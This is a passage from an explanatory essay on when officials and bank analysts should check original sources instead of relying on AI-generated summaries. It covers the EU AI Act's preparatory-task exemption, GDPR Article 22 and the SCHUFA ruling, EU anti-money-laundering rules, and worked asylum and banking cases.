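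If the office adds the check only to claims that officials expect to refuse, and these are half the total, it decides about 941 claims. This reduces the delay but could bias officials toward granting claims, because refusing one takes an hour longer. A bank with the same rule would make it easier to accept a doubtful customer than to reject one. Rereading a random sample of both approvals and refusals would help reveal any such bias.

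Checking the source takes time, so there is good reason to choose carefully which files to check and what to read in them. But checking nothing may not avoid delay, since a wrong refusal can lead to months of appeals.

### Preparatory tasks under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as helping authorities examine asylum claims, helping judges interpret facts and assessing whether a person is creditworthy.

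Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system meets one of four conditions, one of which is that it performs only a preparatory task before the assessment. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, justifies this condition by describing the possible impact of such a system on the later assessment as very low, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Its examples include searching files and the "translation of initial documents". The assumption of very low impact is doubtful for a translation that can turn "not secured" into "secured".

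The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the exemption from high-risk classification to asylum files. A system that only transcribes interviews, translates the transcripts or produces "neutral summaries" could qualify. It would lose the exemption if it assessed the applicant's credibility, linked the statements to the legal framework or added anything the applicant never stated.

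The draft is much stricter about software that only sorts a file. To qualify as a narrow procedural tool, such software must not rank materials by importance or omit any items, but a model has to do both to summarise a 50-page interview. The two tools fall under different conditions of Article 6(3), though both conditions are meant for systems that don't materially influence the decision. Whether the summarising tool qualifies therefore depends on what "neutral" means, and the draft's asylum example doesn't cover a summary that leaves out a second arrest.

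The European Commission treats summaries for judges differently. It does not consider software that transcribes a court hearing high-risk, but that could change if the system also summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments. It is hard to see why selecting arguments for a judge should be riskier than selecting facts for an asylum official, whose decision may matter just as much to the person concerned.

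One of the draft's examples of an exempt use resembles an omission check. A system compares a judge's draft decision with the case file and points out factual questions that the decision doesn't seem to address. The system isn't allowed to suggest the answers. This order helps because the judge has already formed a view before seeing the system's output.

Other limits make the exemption harder to exploit:

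- A provider can't escape the high-risk class just by adding a requirement for human involvement.
- A translation or summary module inside an assistant that steers the eligibility analysis is assessed as part of the whole system.
- A listed system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk.

A provider that claims an exemption must also document its reasoning and register the system, according to Article 6(4) as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

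Most of this doesn't apply to the bank's Portuguese customer. The European Commission doesn't count a system as high-risk if it assesses only companies' creditworthiness. It also says that an accounting firm using AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf, so the firm's system isn't a law enforcement system under the Act. A customer profile can therefore harm a person even if the system that produced it isn't high-risk.

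### Human oversight and the new dates

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. The article doesn't require them to check the source, but it is hard to see how they could oversee a summary without doing so.

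The duty in Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover a summariser that its provider has correctly classed as preparatory. This exemption is based on the assumption that the summary has little influence, and the asylum pilot was too small and too carefully filtered to show that.

The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses in Annex III. The date for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, is 2 August 2028. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Commission's draft mentions a deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, which matters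 for systems already in use.

The Omnibus did not change the preparatory-task exemption or Article 14, but it reworded the duty to promote AI literacy, which also covers exempt systems. Under the official text, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. One sensible measure would be to teach analysts that an accurate summary can still omit the decisive fact.

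The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, and they may change. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* reports that adoption has no formal timetable, although the Commission plans to finish before the rules take effect.

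### Outputs that decide the case in practice

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, each with safeguards.

The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes it less safe for a bank to answer that an analyst always makes the final decision. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for the data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and said its business partners made the actual decisions.

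The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two of the reasons: a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and treating the score as only a preparatory act would leave a gap in people's protection. The German court that referred the case had explained how the gap would arise. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it didn't make the decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had reached the score.

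A similar gap can arise with a summary. An official can't explain why a model left out the second arrest, and the model's developer doesn't decide asylum claims. But the ruling concerned SCHUFA's score, which is used to predict whether a person will pay. A neutral summary contains no prediction or recommendation, so a court could easily find that the ruling doesn't apply to it. The Adverse Media Index described earlier is closer to SCHUFA's score. If a bank rejected nearly everyone who scored above a certain value, the court's reasoning would probably cover the index.

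The best evidence that an expert did not rely too heavily on a summary would be a record of what she read in the source and what she learned there, whereas her signature shows only that she approved the decision.

The Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that the proposal would abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the change.

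### Meaningful human intervention at banks

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation comes closest to requiring source contact. Its rules for banks apply from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5), in the official text on EUR-Lex, allows banks to take decisions that result from automated processes or from "processes involving AI systems", on three conditions:

- The system uses only data that the bank obtained through its customer checks.
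- Any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to make the checks stricter or lighter, is subject to "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that it is accurate and appropriate.
- The customer can get an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

This is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in two ways. It applies to decisions that are only partly automated, so it plausibly covers an analyst who bases a decision on a model's profile. It also applies to acceptances, not just refusals, which matters for the Portuguese company because the bank's most likely mistake is to accept it without knowing about the loan.

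Article 76 doesn't define "meaningful", but it does say that the intervention is meant to ensure an accurate decision. An analyst who reads only the profile can check that the decision fits it, but she can't ensure that the decision is accurate if the profile omits a fact that should have changed it. So there is a strong argument that the rule requires some checking of the source, though a supervisor might accept a well-tested process with sample checks for low-risk customers.

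Other provisions require a bank that processes data about crime to have procedures for distinguishing allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. A model that distorts "prosecutors questioned the director" into "the director faced charges" blurs that distinction. The data must also be accurate, up to date and from reliable sources.

Banks may share AI-generated customer information with one another only if the process had adequate human oversight, and the receiving bank must assess the information before acting on it. Without that assessment, several banks could rely on a report of "No adverse media found" that came from the same failed search.

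The regulation also makes later checks possible. For five years after the relationship ends, banks must keep either unredacted copies of the documents they obtained or references that let them produce the information immediately, so they can't replace the file with a two-page summary.

### Guidance for financial supervisors and judges

Outside the EU, guidance tends to leave more to the institution's judgement. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial institutions would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. For summaries, reliance is the relevant factor, because a bank relies far more on a summary that replaces the auditor's report than on one that helps an analyst navigate it, even if the same model wrote both.

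Guidance for judges in England and Wales has listed summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI since 2023. It holds judges personally responsible for material produced in their name and warns them to take care that the summary is accurate. They can do that only by comparing the summary with the documents.

### When to require a check

These rules don't specify which pages an analyst should open. The formula above suggests that a check is most valuable where a wrong decision would do great harm, where the model's text is especially likely to be wrong, or where reading one short passage would settle the question. Six criteria follow from this.

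| Criterion | Why the model's text is not enough | What a person should read |
|---|---|---|
| The decision harms somebody or is hard to reverse | A single omission can do serious damage | Everything that bears on the decision, including whatever favours the person |
| One passage decides the case | One wrong word can reverse the outcome | The passage and the text around it |
| The exact wording matters | Models drop hedges and broaden claims | The original words |
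| Two records may concern different people | A stranger's crime may end up in the file | The identity details in both records |
| The author gains from the decision | The text may be slanted, or contain hidden instructions | Independent evidence for the author's main claims |
| The expert can't read the source's language | She can't see translation errors | The key passages, with the help of somebody who can read them |

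Any one of these criteria should be enough to require a check, but the last column limits how much to check. Without that limit, analysts applying the criterion about interested authors would have to go back to most documents in customer files, since customers supply them. Analysts need only find independent support for claims that the bank would otherwise accept on the customer's word.

An expert may have to judge from the summary whether a criterion for checking the source applies, and if the summary omits the decisive passage, she won't know that the passage exists. Better wording of the criteria can't fix this. The likely outcome, the author and the language are safer reasons to check the source, because she can know them without reading the summary. She should decide whether any of them calls for a check before she opens the summary.

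#### An easy case

A banker is preparing to visit a bakery that has been a customer for twelve years. She reads a summary of its latest English-language accounts to have something to talk about. The meeting won't lead to a decision about credit or risk, and the baker can correct any mistake during the visit.

The only criterion that applies is the baker's mild interest in looking successful, so the banker can rely on the summary. The bank should still mark the summary as unchecked when filing it, because someone would have to check it against the source before using it to decide on a loan.

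#### A hard case

An asylum applicant was interviewed in Tigrinya through an interpreter. The summary puts her arrest in March, but a translated police summons in the file is dated April. Hundreds of other people are waiting, and the official is inclined to refuse the claim because of the contradiction.

Four criteria apply: the refusal would be harmful, the decision depends heavily on one date, the wording matters, and the official can't read Tigrinya. The official should read the whole transcript, preferably before the summary. If the transcript shows that the applicant was unsure of the month, the contradiction largely disappears. Someone who reads Tigrinya should also check the date on the summons, because the error may be in the translation.

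The queue makes it hard to find time to check the original, and the office may not have a Tigrinya reader available that week. It could still decide other claims in the meantime, but it shouldn't refuse this one because of two dates that nobody has checked in the original. Even a full reading may not settle the matter, since the applicant may have been inconsistent, but a refusal would then be based on something she said.

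#### A borderline case

A bank is inclined to accept a Portuguese company as a customer. The language model's summary contains nothing alarming, no one would be refused service, and the bank could close the account later. A full reading would take five hours and require a colleague who knows Portuguese.

Two criteria still apply. The analyst can't read the report, and although the auditors are independent, the company's own managers prepare the accounts and their notes. An EU bank will also soon need meaningful human intervention before it accepts the customer.

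A partial check seems right here. A colleague who reads Portuguese could spend half an hour on the key passages, including the notes on directors and their families, and should find the loan on page 87. The analyst would then check further, because that one passage might decide the case and she would have a relative to identify and search for.

A person would probably not find the note on page 64 about the factory's lease in that half hour. The bank could accept that if the company only wants a current account. If the company wants a ten-year loan that it plans to repay from the factory's earnings, somebody should read the whole report.
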